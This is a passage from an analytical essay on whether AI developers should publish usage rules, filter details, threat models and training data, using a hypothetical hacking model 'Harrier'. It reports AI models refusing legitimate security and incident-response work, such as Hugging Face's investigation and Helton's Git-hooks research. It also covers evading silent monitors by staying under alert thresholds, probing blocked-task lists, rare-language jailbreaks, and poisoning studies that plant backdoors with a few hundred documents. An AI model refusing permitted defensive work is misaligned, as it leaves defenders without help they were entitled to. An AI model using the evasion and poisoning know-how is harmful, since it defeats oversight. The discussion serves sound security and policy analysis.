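The table applies these limits to claims that Harrier's maker, or the developer of a closed model, might publish.

| Claim | What an outsider can do | How far the claim is checkable |
|---|---|---|
| "Our model scored 80% on this benchmark" | Repeat the benchmark with the same settings | Checkable, if the outsider has the same access |
| "We forbid unauthorised hacking" | Read the usage policy | Checkable as a rule, but not as a record of enforcement |
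| "The model refuses to write ransomware" | Try many requests | Partly: one failure disproves it, but no number of refusals proves it |
| "We trained on 40,000 exploit programs" | Search released data, or use membership inference | Partly |
| "We kept test questions out of training" | Search released data | Partly with the data; otherwise a matter of trust |
| "We removed exploit code before training" | Test the model's hacking ability | Mostly trust, because a weak result could have other causes |
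| "We used no other data" | Repeat training steps, if the developer made this possible | Trust for almost every current model |
| "Our filters rarely block legitimate work" | Send legitimate requests and count refusals | Partly, because the outsider's requests may not be typical |

Developers could make some of these claims easier to check later with little effort. Zingg and colleagues mention publishing a dataset's fingerprint in a public, time-stamped record. If Harrier's maker did this before training, it could not quietly remove the thirty test challenges after a buyer complained. The fingerprint would not prove that the company used the dataset or used nothing else, but an auditor who later gained access would know which files to ask for.

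## Does disclosure deter misuse?

A disclosure may change how people behave even if outsiders can only partly check it. It could discourage people from using a model to break into systems, make developers more careful about what they train on and what they promise, and let outsiders find faults and press for repairs. Happe and colleagues request transparency in a single sentence and do not separate these effects, but a disclosure can easily have one without the others. For example, a published usage policy may make a developer more careful even if attackers ignore it.

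### When a published rule changes a decision

Deterrence theory treats an offender as someone who weighs costs against benefits. In its simplest form, a person goes ahead when:

gain > (chance of being caught × penalty) + cost of trying

The chance that matters is the one the person believes in, because a risk he has never heard of cannot put him off.

Suppose a man wants a model's help to break into an online shop, and expects to make $500. He thinks there is a 2% chance that the developer will notice and report him, and he would count the penalty as a $5,000 loss. Getting past the model's refusals would take an evening, which he values at $50. The table shows how his decision changes.

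| Situation | Gain | Chance of being caught, as he sees it | Expected penalty | Cost of trying | Does he go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No published rule | $500 | 2% | $100 | $50 | Yes |
| The developer publishes a rule against hacking | $500 | 2% | $100 | $50 | Yes |
| The developer also publishes convincing evidence of enforcement | $500 | 10% | $500 | $50 | No |
| He switches to an open model without safeguards | $400 | 0.5% | $25 | $200 | Yes |

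The rule alone does not deter the attacker, because he already knew that the break-in was forbidden. He gives up only if he comes to believe that his chance of being caught is at least 9%. News that the developer closes accounts and reports their owners to the police might persuade him that the risk is that high, but a longer list of forbidden activities would not.

Honest disclosure can also weaken deterrence. Another user believes she has a 12% chance of being caught, so she stays away. If the developer then publishes figures showing that it catches only 3% of such users, her expected cost falls from $650 to $200 and she goes ahead. A developer with weak enforcement may therefore deter more people by keeping quiet about it, though this is also a reason to improve enforcement.

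The last row shows the most serious problem for any single developer. The open model is less capable and harder to set up, so the man makes less money, but he still commits the crime. He would give up only if the open model were so poor that he expected to make less than $225. Real intruders have such alternatives. The attacks the NCSC described in November 2026 relied partly on cheap open models and on access bought from illegal resellers.

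### Warnings shown to intruders

Criminologists have tested experimentally whether written warnings change what computer intruders do. None of these experiments involved an AI service, so they are indirect evidence about published AI policies. Developers' abuse reports are little help because they cover only users whom a company caught, not people who never tried.

In the best-known study, *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014), researchers set up computers at a large American university for intruders to attack. Each computer rejected a certain number of password guesses and then let the intruder in. Some computers, chosen at random, then displayed a banner warning that the law prohibited unauthorised use and that the university monitored the system and might give evidence of crimes to the police. The others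 displayed no warning. The researchers recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers in one experiment and 3,768 on 502 in another.

The banner shortened intruders' visits, but it did not make them leave immediately or come back less often. According to START, a research consortium that helped fund the work, it raised by more than 20% the probability that an intruder would end a session sooner. Maimon argued that a hacker can do much less damage in five minutes than in ten. His argument is reasonable for someone exploring by hand, but less so for a program that copies a file in seconds.

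*The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015) tested a shorter message, which told intruders that the system was under continuous surveillance. Over seven months in 2013, intruders broke into 660 of the researchers' computers, about half of which displayed the message. Intruders who saw it were less likely to type commands during longer first visits, which the researchers called "modest support" for deterrence. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, reports no significant effect on first visits as a whole, or on whether intruders returned.

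The effect may also depend on the intruder. Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, compared intruders who had administrator rights, which give full control of the computer, with those who had fewer rights. The banner made intruders with fewer rights less likely to explore the system or change its files, but it did not deter those with administrator rights, who could do the most harm. Holt (2017), in *On the Value of Honeypots to Produce Policy Recommendations*, points out that intruders with administrator rights were about three quarters of the sample, and that they were more likely to change file permissions if they saw the banner. Like the 2014 paper, the study by Testa and colleagues used 502 computers at a large American university, so it probably draws on the same experiment and should not count as separate confirmation.

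Some intruders respond to a warning by hiding better. Criminologists call it restrictive deterrence when an offender carries on but changes his behaviour to lower the risk of being caught. In *Predictably Deterrable?*, Maimon, Testa and colleagues (2019) found that clear signs of surveillance made intruders more likely to enter commands that cover their tracks. A developer that announces its monitoring could likewise see fewer careless attempts and more disguised ones.

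A more basic objection to this research comes from *Honeypots in the age of universal attacks and the Internet of Things*. Vetterl (2020) repeated the test with decoy computers in two year-long studies and found no deterrent effect. The decoys mostly recorded automated programs, and human intruders were orders of magnitude rarer than earlier researchers had assumed. A legal notice cannot deter a simple program that guesses passwords. When Vetterl invited the few human intruders to take part in a survey, none agreed.

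CrimeSolutions rates warning banners "Ineffective", which seems fair if the aim is to stop break-ins, but the rating does not apply directly to AI services. An intruder sees the banner only after breaking in, whereas a customer can read a usage policy before doing anything wrong. Intruders are also usually anonymous, while a customer of a closed model has an account, a payment method and perhaps a verified identity, so a threat to act against him is more believable. However, every human intruder in the treatment group had the banner on his screen, but few customers read a usage policy, and someone who runs a hacking agent through a reseller may never see one.

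### Warnings to people who buy attacks

Customers of "booters" may be a closer match for the casual user of an AI model. Booters are websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks for a few dollars a month. Their customers need little skill, many are young, and many wrongly believe the service is legal.

From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. The adverts appeared when people in the UK searched for booter services, which carry out these attacks for a fee. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared attacks on British and American targets, which had both been rising. The slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 in 2017 to about zero during the campaign, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Widely reported court cases had no consistent effect.

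Collier and colleagues think that booter customers rely on a shared story that these attacks are harmless and effectively legal, and that the adverts worked by contradicting it before new customers got involved. They do not think the adverts made customers recalculate their risk. If they are right, a published rule can sometimes work without changing anyone's estimate of the chance of being caught. It would work on people who did not know they were about to do something wrong, whom the simple deterrence condition leaves out.

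Later campaigns were less successful. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, evaluated seven campaigns in six European countries, using similar countries without adverts for comparison. Five campaigns had no significant overall effect. Attacks fell by 36.1% during the Portuguese campaign but rose by 29.6% during one of the Dutch ones. Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that police visits to potential offenders in the same period may have contributed to the British result. If so, warnings may need visible enforcement to be believable.

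Police have also tried closing the booters themselves, but substitutes can appear quickly. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied an international operation that seized 49 web domains in December 2022 and 13 more the following May. Over half of the sites in the first group returned, typically within a day, and all of the second group did, typically within two days. The returning sites lost 80–90% of their visitors. The first round of seizures cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, but the effect lasted about six weeks at most, and the second round had very little effect.

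Small obstacles can still put off casual customers. Collier and colleagues cite research on vDOS, a large booter whose customers could no longer pay through PayPal. Only 11% of those who had used PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Some of the others probably went to a different booter, but many may have decided that a cryptocurrency account was too much trouble. In the deterrence condition, this trouble is the effort of trying, and a developer increases it more through refusals and identity checks than through anything it publishes.

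### Committed criminals and newcomers

Happe and colleagues argue that malicious hackers ignore voluntary codes, and they extend this point to human oversight, in which a person approves each step a hacking agent takes. Oversight helps a well-meaning operator avoid accidents, but a criminal can approve the attack. A published guideline has the same weakness because it depends on the reader's goodwill.

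However, their paper also describes people whom a guideline might influence. Security professionals used to spend years in training, where they learned the ethics of the work along with the techniques. AI lets beginners skip that training, which leaves what Happe and colleagues call a "capability-ethics gap". A student who asks an agent to "check" a neighbour's router may not realise that he needs the neighbour's permission. If the model declines and links to a short rule about permission, he learns some of what the training would have taught him. Some evidence from other settings suggests that warnings can change casual behaviour. Moneva and Leukfeldt cite an experiment in which some warning banners halved visits to a barely legal pornography website.

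Such a rule must be enforced to keep deterring people who are merely testing the limits. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (April 2026), Helton described joining Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. His approval stated that writing ransomware was still forbidden, yet Claude Code wrote some when he asked. He concluded that the controls were closer to a suggestion than a barrier. This is one user's test of a model that Anthropic has since replaced, but the danger is general, because anyone who breaks a published rule without consequences learns that the risk was lower than the rule implied.

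Disclosure therefore probably has a small and uneven effect on users. Publishing rules may stop some people who are curious, careless or badly informed, especially if the developer visibly enforces them. It probably does little to stop a criminal who has already chosen a victim. But discouraging beginners matters more now that capable agents let them do serious damage than it did when they could only run simple scripts.

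### Does openness keep developers honest?

A developer also weighs gains against the chance of being caught. Zingg and colleagues doubt that openness keeps developers honest when detection is unlikely. They also warn that openness can give users a false sense of security if they assume somebody would have noticed a problem.

They are also doubtful because blame is hard to assign. A few poisoned documents are often enough to hide a fault in a model. If someone finds them, the developer can say that an outsider must have planted them on a web page that its crawler happened to collect.

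Suppose a dishonest company expects to gain $3 million from a hidden fault, and would lose $50 million if someone proved that it was responsible. Outsiders have a 10% chance of finding the fault in the published data and, if they find it, a 20% chance of proving who planted it. The company's expected loss is 0.10 × 0.20 × $50 million, or $1 million, so cheating pays. If every discovery led to proof, the expected loss would be $5 million and cheating would not pay. The expected loss would also reach $5 million if enough additional people searched the data to raise the chance of finding the fault to 50%.

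Openness still makes cheating harder. Zingg and colleagues explain that the maker of a closed model has to avoid suspicious behaviour and pass whatever tests outsiders can run, while the maker of a fully open model must also hide the fault from anyone who examines the data, code and weights. Openness may have more influence on a company that is careless rather than deceitful, because such a company has no reason to hide sloppy work cleverly and outsiders are more likely to find it.

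Disclosure may also discourage developers from training on questionable material. Zingg and colleagues expect legal and ethical concerns to make open developers more cautious about what they train on, which may make their models perform somewhat worse. For a hacking model, that could mean leaving out stolen exploits or records of a break-in at a customer. But a developer can avoid this pressure by publishing less, and the supply of open training data has already shrunk. Voluntary disclosure therefore puts the most pressure on companies that were already willing to be open.

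Behavioural guidelines put pressure on developers in a different way, because anyone with an account can test whether the model follows them. Helton's demonstration was embarrassing only because Anthropic had said the activity was forbidden. Without a stated rule, he would have shown only that a capable model can write malicious software, which was already well known. The risk of embarrassment gives developers a reason to fix their safeguards, but also to promise less, because it is much harder to show that a model has broken a vague rule about "responsible use".

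### Faults that outsiders can find

The strongest argument for open data is that outsiders can find harmful material in it, which is useful even if disclosure deters no one. In 2022 LAION, a German nonprofit, released LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion images with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 entries that he suspected were child sexual abuse material. He found them partly by comparing digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed about a thousand. LAION took the dataset offline and in August 2024 released a new version without 2,236 suspect links.

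Thiel could do this because LAION had published the list. He did not have to get LAION's permission or prove which models had been trained on which images. Developers with closed data may have collected the same material, but outsiders have no comparable way to look for it.

However, the correction came late. The dataset had been public for well over a year before Thiel's report, and developers had already trained and released models on it. LAION could correct its list, but it could not recall those models or remove what they had learned. Zingg and colleagues stress that a model, unlike ordinary software, has no simple and reliable patch. Methods for making a model forget something often fail, and retraining is expensive. An outsider who finds a fault in training data may therefore help improve the next model much more than the current one.

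Thiel also had a list of known images to compare against. A researcher could search a hacking model's data in a similar way for published malware, leaked passwords or benchmark questions. If Harrier's maker had included a client's stolen passwords in its practice tasks, the client could find and change them. A deliberately disguised fault would not be on such a list. The LAION-5B case is therefore good evidence that outsiders can find known kinds of bad material, but weak evidence that they would find a well-hidden backdoor.

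### What unclear rules cost defenders

Vague rules can deter legitimate users more than criminals. Suppose a penetration tester expects to save $300 by asking a model to help with authorised work, but would lose $20,000 of business if the developer suspended her account. If she thinks there is a 5% chance of that, her expected loss is $1,000 and she doesn't ask. A criminal with a disposable account worth $20 faces an expected loss of $1 at the same 5%, so he asks anyway. If the developer published a clear rule that allowed her work, and she came to believe that the risk was only 0.1%, her expected loss would fall to $20 and she would ask. The rule would make almost no difference to the criminal, because his expected loss was already only $1.

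Helton ran into a milder form of this problem before he was approved. He asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new settings for Git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code. The tool refused with a message that the request appeared to violate the usage policy, and directed him to an application form. Approval took a few days, which is a nuisance for someone doing research.

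A refusal can do much more harm during a break-in, as Hugging Face found in July 2026 when Opus would not help investigate. Incident response involves reading malicious code and reconstructing what an intruder did, so a defender's requests can look a lot like an attacker's. Hugging Face could turn to an open-weight model because it had the expertise and equipment to run one, but a hospital or a small business might have had no alternative.

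Advance notice would have let Hugging Face apply for approval early or keep another model ready. A general list of blocked activities is probably not enough. Anthropic publicly described its blocked categories that same month, but a responder needs to know whether the model will accept particular tasks, such as decoding a suspicious file or tracing how an intruder moved through the network.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access requests within two days, which is quick for a company preparing for an attack but very slow for one whose data is already being stolen. Security teams can reduce the risk of having to wait during an attack by testing their emergency procedures on a model beforehand. They would have to repeat the test after every significant change to the model or its filters, unless the developer told them which defensive tasks the change affected.

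## Does publishing behavioural guidelines help attackers?

A security team that knew exactly which tasks a model refuses would not have to find out by rehearsing its emergency procedures on the model. That knowledge would save an attacker the same effort. Security experts have argued for well over a century about how much it is safe to let an opponent know, first about ciphers and later about software, and their answers depend heavily on how the defence works.

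### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher must not depend on secrecy, so that no harm follows if it falls into enemy hands. Claude Shannon later shortened this rule to "the enemy knows the system". Modern cryptographers apply it to the encryption method, which everyone may know as long as the key, a short secret value, stays hidden.

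Some secrets are much easier to replace than others. If a spy steals an army's encryption key, the army can choose a new one the same day. But if the army relied on a secret encryption method and the spy learned it, the army would have to invent another and teach it to everyone who sends messages. Security experts call relying on a secret method "security through obscurity", usually as a criticism.

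Kerckhoffs advised armies to assume that the enemy would learn how their ciphers worked. An AI developer following this principle would write rules that still work after attackers have read them. A rule that lets the model help anyone who claims to be a penetration tester fails this test, but a rule that requires proof of identity and of the system owner's permission mostly passes it. The principle does not settle whether the developer should publish either rule, since Kerckhoffs did not ask armies to publish their ciphers.

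Like a cryptographic key, a filter's threshold is a single number that the developer can change quickly, but it has only a few equally good replacements, far fewer than a key has. If attackers learn that a filter blocks every request scoring above 0.7, the developer cannot simply lower the threshold to 0.2, because the filter would then block a lot of legitimate work.

### The quarrel over software flaws

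In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the vendor first and publishes later, ideally once a patch exists. In full disclosure, she publishes everything immediately. Supporters of full disclosure argue that users cannot protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about, and that vendors fix flaws faster under public pressure. Opponents reply that publishing before a patch exists gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw before it is fixed.

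Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. This evidence that disclosure causes attacks is weaker than it seems, because the figure leaves out disclosed flaws that few attackers ever used and does not show how many attackers already knew about a flaw before its disclosure. But it is a good reason for defenders not to count on having weeks to respond.

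Older evidence suggested that knowledge spread more slowly. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) drew on interviews with network security experts, who said that news of an attack often took surprisingly long to reach other attackers. Many attackers followed step-by-step scripts and did not know what to do when a step failed. The delay gave vendors time to prepare a patch before announcing a flaw. Capable AI agents probably shorten that time, because they can work out why a step failed.

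Both sides of the debate assume that somebody can fix the flaw. Lent and colleagues discuss an imaginary case in which many patients have a medical implant with a serious flaw, and the manufacturer has gone out of business, leaving no vendor to coordinate with. Publishing the flaw could frighten or endanger the patients. In cases like this, researchers sometimes tell only an emergency response team or another trusted group.

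The debate over disclosing flaws applies to gaps between a rule and the filter that enforces it. It has little bearing on a published rule against writing ransomware, because such a rule is not a flaw. A researcher who finds that the filter misses some kind of request has good reason to tell the developer first, and the developer has good reason not to describe the gap in its guidelines.

### When secrecy helps defenders

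Computer experts warn against security through obscurity, while soldiers learn that "loose lips sink ships". Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, explains how both can be right. He sorts disclosures into four cases by how much they would help attackers and how much they would help defenders. The examples in the table apply his scheme to an AI developer's guidelines.

| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
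|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain: "We forbid ransomware" | Open source: which defensive tasks an access tier allows |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military: the score at which a filter alerts staff | Information sharing: a newly discovered gap in a filter |

Swire's 2001 draft illustrates the military case with a pit hidden under leaves. The pit works well against the first intruder on the path, but badly once intruders can come back, learn from their mistakes and tell their friends. Secrecy therefore helps most when attacks are rare, attackers learn little from each one, and they cannot share what they learn. It also makes more sense when openness would not improve the defence.

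Most computer defences do not meet these conditions. Hackers can probe a firewall thousands of times at almost no cost and post the results online. When Swire wrote his draft, the US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks on its computers a month.

Swire later debated Aitel, of the security company Immunity, on a security mailing list about whether a hidden trap could protect a program (Aitel, 2004, *Re: Security & Obscurity*). Aitel objected that an attacker can run any program as many times as he needs. Swire answered that the attacker cannot always do so if the program runs on someone else's system. Aitel's objection applies well to an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can try as many requests as he likes in private. Swire's answer applies to a closed model, whose developer can count an attacker's attempts and suspend his account.

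A closed model also resembles Swire's military case because one party controls the defences. Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when many separate users have to protect themselves, when nobody can inform only the friendly ones, and when no one has the authority to put a defence in place everywhere. The developer of a closed model can change its filters for every customer at once, and outsiders cannot install better ones. Outsiders can still report faults, but publishing the filters' details would not spread a defence in the way that publishing a software flaw can.

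A developer is not necessarily a good judge of what to hide. In his 2001 draft, Swire argues that government agencies and companies with monopoly power tend to keep more secret than is good for society. A developer may call a rule sensitive because it helps attackers or because it is embarrassing.

How much attackers learn from each attempt is also hard to estimate. In *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004), the security expert Adam Shostack warned that defenders who underestimate this will make bad decisions, such as assuming that attackers need weeks to work something out. He added that nobody really knows how well the underground market for such information works. Swire agreed that the estimate was often difficult, but named surveillance as the one clear case where secrecy is essential.

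### Why AI may differ from software

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, warns AI researchers against applying conclusions about software disclosure to their own field. Disclosure tends to favour defenders if attackers would soon have made the discovery themselves and defenders can act on it. Software often meets the second condition because a vendor can write a patch and easily send it to users. Shevlane and Dafoe argue against assuming the same of AI research, since some misuses have no adequate defence. For example, a patch cannot stop people from trusting an imitation of a familiar voice.

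Their argument is theoretical and concerns research papers, not a company's rules. The same kind of disclosure could also be fairly safe when it concerns a filter but harmful for much longer when it concerns the model's training. A developer can correct a faulty filter on its own servers, perhaps within hours, and every customer gets the new version. Changing what the model has learned to refuse is slower and less reliable, and if the weights are public, old copies remain in use whatever the developer does.

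### Rules that attackers already know

Usage policies are the easiest guidelines to judge because they mostly contain information attackers already have. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, publishing such information does almost no harm.

A behaviour specification can help attackers more if it explains how the model decides borderline cases. For example, if the published rule is that the model helps only users who mention a testing contract, impostors learn what to claim. But they could also guess this, so keeping the rule secret would work only for a while. Checking contracts before granting access would guard against impostors even if they had read the rule.

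Rules for granting verified access are safer to publish if they are hard to meet even for someone who knows them. Anthropic, for example, asks for evidence of a testing firm's work. An impostor who reads this learns what to forge, but still has to produce forgeries that pass a check. The developer can publish the requirement without revealing how its staff detect false documents.

### Learning a list of blocked tasks by trial

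A detailed list of blocked tasks is a harder case, because publishing it saves an attacker the work of finding out what is blocked. Suppose a closed service sorts security requests into ten types, blocks six of them, and suspends an account after five blocked requests. An attacker who does not know the list tries one request of each type. The fifth block gets his first account suspended, so he needs a second to finish. If the service publishes the list, he can learn which types are blocked without triggering any blocks.

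Knowing that the service suspends an account after five blocks also helps the attacker. He can stop using his first account after four blocks and finish on his second, and the service suspends neither.

| What the service publishes | Blocks while he learns the list | Accounts he uses to learn it | Accounts he loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the list nor the limit | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the limit | 6 | 2 | 0 |
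| The list | 0 | 0 | 0 |

How much the list helps an attacker depends on the price of an account. If he can open disposable accounts for $20 each, reading the list saves him at most $40, too little to change many criminals' plans. If every account requires a verified identity and a convincing false one costs $1,000, the list saves him up to $2,000. Each suspension would then also leave the service with a photograph, a document or a payment record that might help the police.

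Verification also lets the service count blocks for each person instead of each account. An attacker with only one usable identity must stop after his fourth block to avoid suspension. If he tries the ten types in random order, on average he reaches that point after 6.3 attempts and has found 2.3 of the four types that the service allows, whereas a published list would give him all four. Keeping the list secret therefore hinders attackers more on a well-controlled service than on one where anybody can open another account.

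Attackers can reduce this cost by sharing it. If 100 of them split the $2,000, each pays $20, and the advantage of verified accounts largely disappears. Swire's third condition then fails, and so does the case for secrecy. The service could make the shared copy useless by changing the list regularly, but honest customers would also have to keep finding out what had changed.

Publishing the list also affects what the service's staff can learn from blocked requests. An attacker can read the list without leaving a trace, instead of setting off six warnings by testing what is blocked. But honest users who read it will be blocked by accident less often. Suppose the service used to block 990 honest users and 10 attackers a month, and after publication it blocks 200 honest users and 5 attackers. The staff now see half as many attackers, but attackers' share of blocked users rises from 1% to 2.4%,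 so the staff waste less time on innocent people. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many cases they can investigate and how much damage the five unseen attackers do.

The list does not give the attacker any hacking ability, either. He learns which four types of task the service will perform, so he can take the other six to a different model sooner. That saves him time, but the developer has not helped him with anything it meant to block.

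### Detection thresholds and silent monitoring

Swire contrasts the hidden pit with a hidden camera. An intruder who falls into the pit learns where it is, and so does anyone watching, but an intruder can walk past the camera many times without knowing it exists. Secrecy therefore protects a camera for much longer than a pit, and Swire concludes that openness about firewalls and packaged software should not extend to tools for detecting intruders.

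AI services use filters that block requests and monitors that let requests through but quietly alert staff. Hiding a filter's threshold gains a developer only limited time if attackers can test the filter repeatedly, because each refusal shows them roughly where the limit is. Hiding a silent monitor's threshold could help much more, since an attacker who knew that the monitor alerted staff after twenty suspicious requests in a day could stop at nineteen.

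Developers can reveal secret monitoring by acting on what it finds. During the Second World War, the Allies could read German naval messages, but if they had steered every convoy away from the submarines, the Germans might have realised that their code was broken. A developer that suspends an account as soon as its monitor raises an alert gives the user a similar clue. Waiting makes the clue weaker but gives the attacker more time to do harm.

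Shevlane and Dafoe also recognise that knowledge of a detection system can help people evade it. Some research finds that knowledge of a model's guardrails can raise attackers' success rates. The evidence that Zingg and colleagues review concerns open weights, training data and training pipelines, not published rules. Weights give an attacker far more to work with than a usage policy does, so these results are a poor guide to the risk of publishing one. They are more relevant to publishing a filter or details of its training.

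Swire suggests that defenders can recover some of the advantage of secrecy by moving their pit traps at random. An AI service could likewise vary its thresholds between accounts or from week to week, so that what an attacker learns about them soon becomes less useful. But honest users might then see the model accept a task on Monday and refuse it on Thursday. Random changes therefore suit monitors that silently alert staff much better than visible refusals, because an alert that staff dismiss does not interrupt the user's work.

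Even open-source security experts use some secrecy, according to a follow-up study by Swire, which he announced in *New paper on theory of disclosure for security & competitive reasons* (2005).

### The case for public threat models

Developers could explain their defences without revealing thresholds by publishing a threat model, a document that sets out what could go wrong with a system and what its designers have done about it. In *Publish Your Threat Models!*, Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) urge software companies to do this routinely. Customers could then compare the threats a product covers with the ones they worry about, instead of accepting a promise that it is secure. A hospital, for instance, could see where an infusion pump sends its records before buying it.

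Kohnfelder and Shostack give more than ten examples of published threat models or similar documents. One is the explanation of risks that Apple and Google released for their system for notifying people of exposure to COVID-19. Many critics had been objecting to designs they had imagined, and Kohnfelder and Shostack think the document improved the debate by showing them the actual design. Their evidence is such examples and their own long experience. They have not measured whether products with public threat models suffer fewer attacks, which they leave to later research.

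Kohnfelder and Shostack reject the objection that a published threat model gives attackers a roadmap. They say it describes how a company has secured its product, not how to break in, and that if publishing it would help an attacker, the product probably has a real weakness that the company should fix. They also point to Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, where the Stuxnet computer worm reached its target despite the secrecy. "Dedicated attackers create their own roadmaps," they write. That is true of a state with years to prepare, but less true of casual offenders who give up when a task becomes tedious.

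Their guidance on redaction is more cautious than the title suggests. A company should start from its internal document, reduce the detail, and remove trade secrets and private information. It should then restore any context outsiders need and check how a malicious reader could use the result. It should keep descriptions of threats it has dealt with, because customers will otherwise wonder whether it considered them. If a defence has to stay secret, the company should mention that it exists. Banknote printers, for example, acknowledge that notes contain secret marks for detecting forgeries but don't reveal them.

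Suppose Harrier's maker keeps the weights on its own servers and follows this advice. Its threat model might include these entries:

| Threat | What the company publishes | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A customer attacks a system without permission | Customers must prove that the owner agreed, and staff check the proof | How staff recognise forged documents |
| A user keeps rewording a refused request | Repeated blocks lead to a review and possibly suspension | The number of blocks and the period |
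| A user avoids the visible filters | A separate monitor looks for suspicious patterns | The patterns and thresholds |
| The model helps with an attack despite its training | This sometimes happens, and the company tests for it before each release | The particular requests that succeeded |

Customers could learn a good deal from the second column, including that repeated blocks might get them suspended, but attackers would learn little that they could not guess.

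The analogy with software becomes strained in the last row. Kohnfelder and Shostack assume that a company can usually fix or redesign whatever is too dangerous to disclose. The only exceptions they have met were in products already on sale, where a fix would have stopped older systems from working. With language models, it is normal for a problem to have no ready fix. A developer may know that some harmful requests succeed but have no reliable way to patch the model, so fixing the problem before publishing can mean waiting for the next model.

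This weakens their argument for publishing full details, but not for admitting in general terms that safeguards can fail. Attackers already know that safeguards sometimes fail, and a customer who believes they never do may give the model too much access. The developer of a closed model can make the general admission immediately and describe a specific gap in a filter after fixing it. If the flaw comes from the model's training, the developer may have to keep the details private until it retires the model, which it cannot do once the weights are public.

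## Does publishing training data help attackers?

A developer cannot take back a dataset once others have copied it, though it can change a published rule or a filter's threshold within a day. Attackers might use released training data to plan attacks on the model, plant material that a later model will learn from, or train their own hacking model. The evidence is much better for some of these dangers than for others, and in several of the most worrying experiments, researchers assumed that the attacker had seen no disclosed material.

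### Finding gaps in safety training

Researchers have repeatedly found that models are easier to jailbreak in languages that are rare in their training data. Zingg and colleagues think this is probably because a model is competent enough in such a language to answer a request, but not to identify it as harmful. If a developer released its data, an attacker could measure how much general text and how many safety examples it contained in each language, then choose a language in which the model was probably easy to jailbreak.

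Zingg and colleagues infer this danger from the findings about languages. They report no experiment comparing attackers with and without the training data, and they ask future researchers to measure how much risk open data adds.

The advantage may well be small. Suppose a model would accept a harmful request in 3 of 39 languages. An attacker who tried the languages in random order would need ten attempts on average to succeed, while one who had studied the training data might need only one or two. As with a published list of blocked tasks, saving those attempts would matter on a closed service that suspends accounts, but hardly at all on a downloaded model. Even without the dataset, an attacker could guess which languages are rare on the web and try those first.

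The same reasoning could apply to security tasks. If Harrier's safety examples covered web servers thoroughly but hardly mentioned factory equipment, a reader could guess where its refusals were weaker. But the company could count the examples on each topic before releasing the data and add more where there were few. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that safety examples in more languages reduce the problem.

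Secrecy also protects training data less than a developer might hope. Zingg and colleagues cite researchers who recovered pieces of training data from closed models by querying them.

### How little planted material a model needs

Researchers have tested data poisoning much more directly. Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, an outsider would have to get 260 million tokens into the training set, which is a lot of text.

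Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depended on the number of planted documents rather than their percentage of the training data. The team, from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more text, but the number of planted documents was 100, 250 or 500 regardless of model size. The documents were designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

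The fault made models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance rather than a security breach. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without training the models further. They did not test whether the fault would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they planted a fault that switched a model's output from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

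A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that planted text could lead a model to take a harmful action. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was planted. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path that a user might well mention. For 92.7% of the test prompts containing it, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. The poisoned agents did as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tasks, so a buyer's capability tests would not have revealed the fault.

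That experiment, however, used about 500,000 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 and used the rare string, the largest agent issued the command for only 1.4% of prompts, and they had enough computing power for only one such run. It is too early to conclude that 250 documents could make a hacking agent run a stranger's commands.

Evidence on whether planted faults survive later training is mixed. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises a study in which three of four kinds of fault persisted when researchers planted 0.1% of the pre-training data. The fourth, which made models easier to jailbreak, persisted less strongly. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), later training on clean human preferences deactivated a fault planted during fine-tuning. The effect of model size also varied between experiments.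 Hu and colleagues had more success with larger models, but another team found that, after clean fine-tuning, larger models kept less of a planted preference for one company over its rival.

### What lists and filters add

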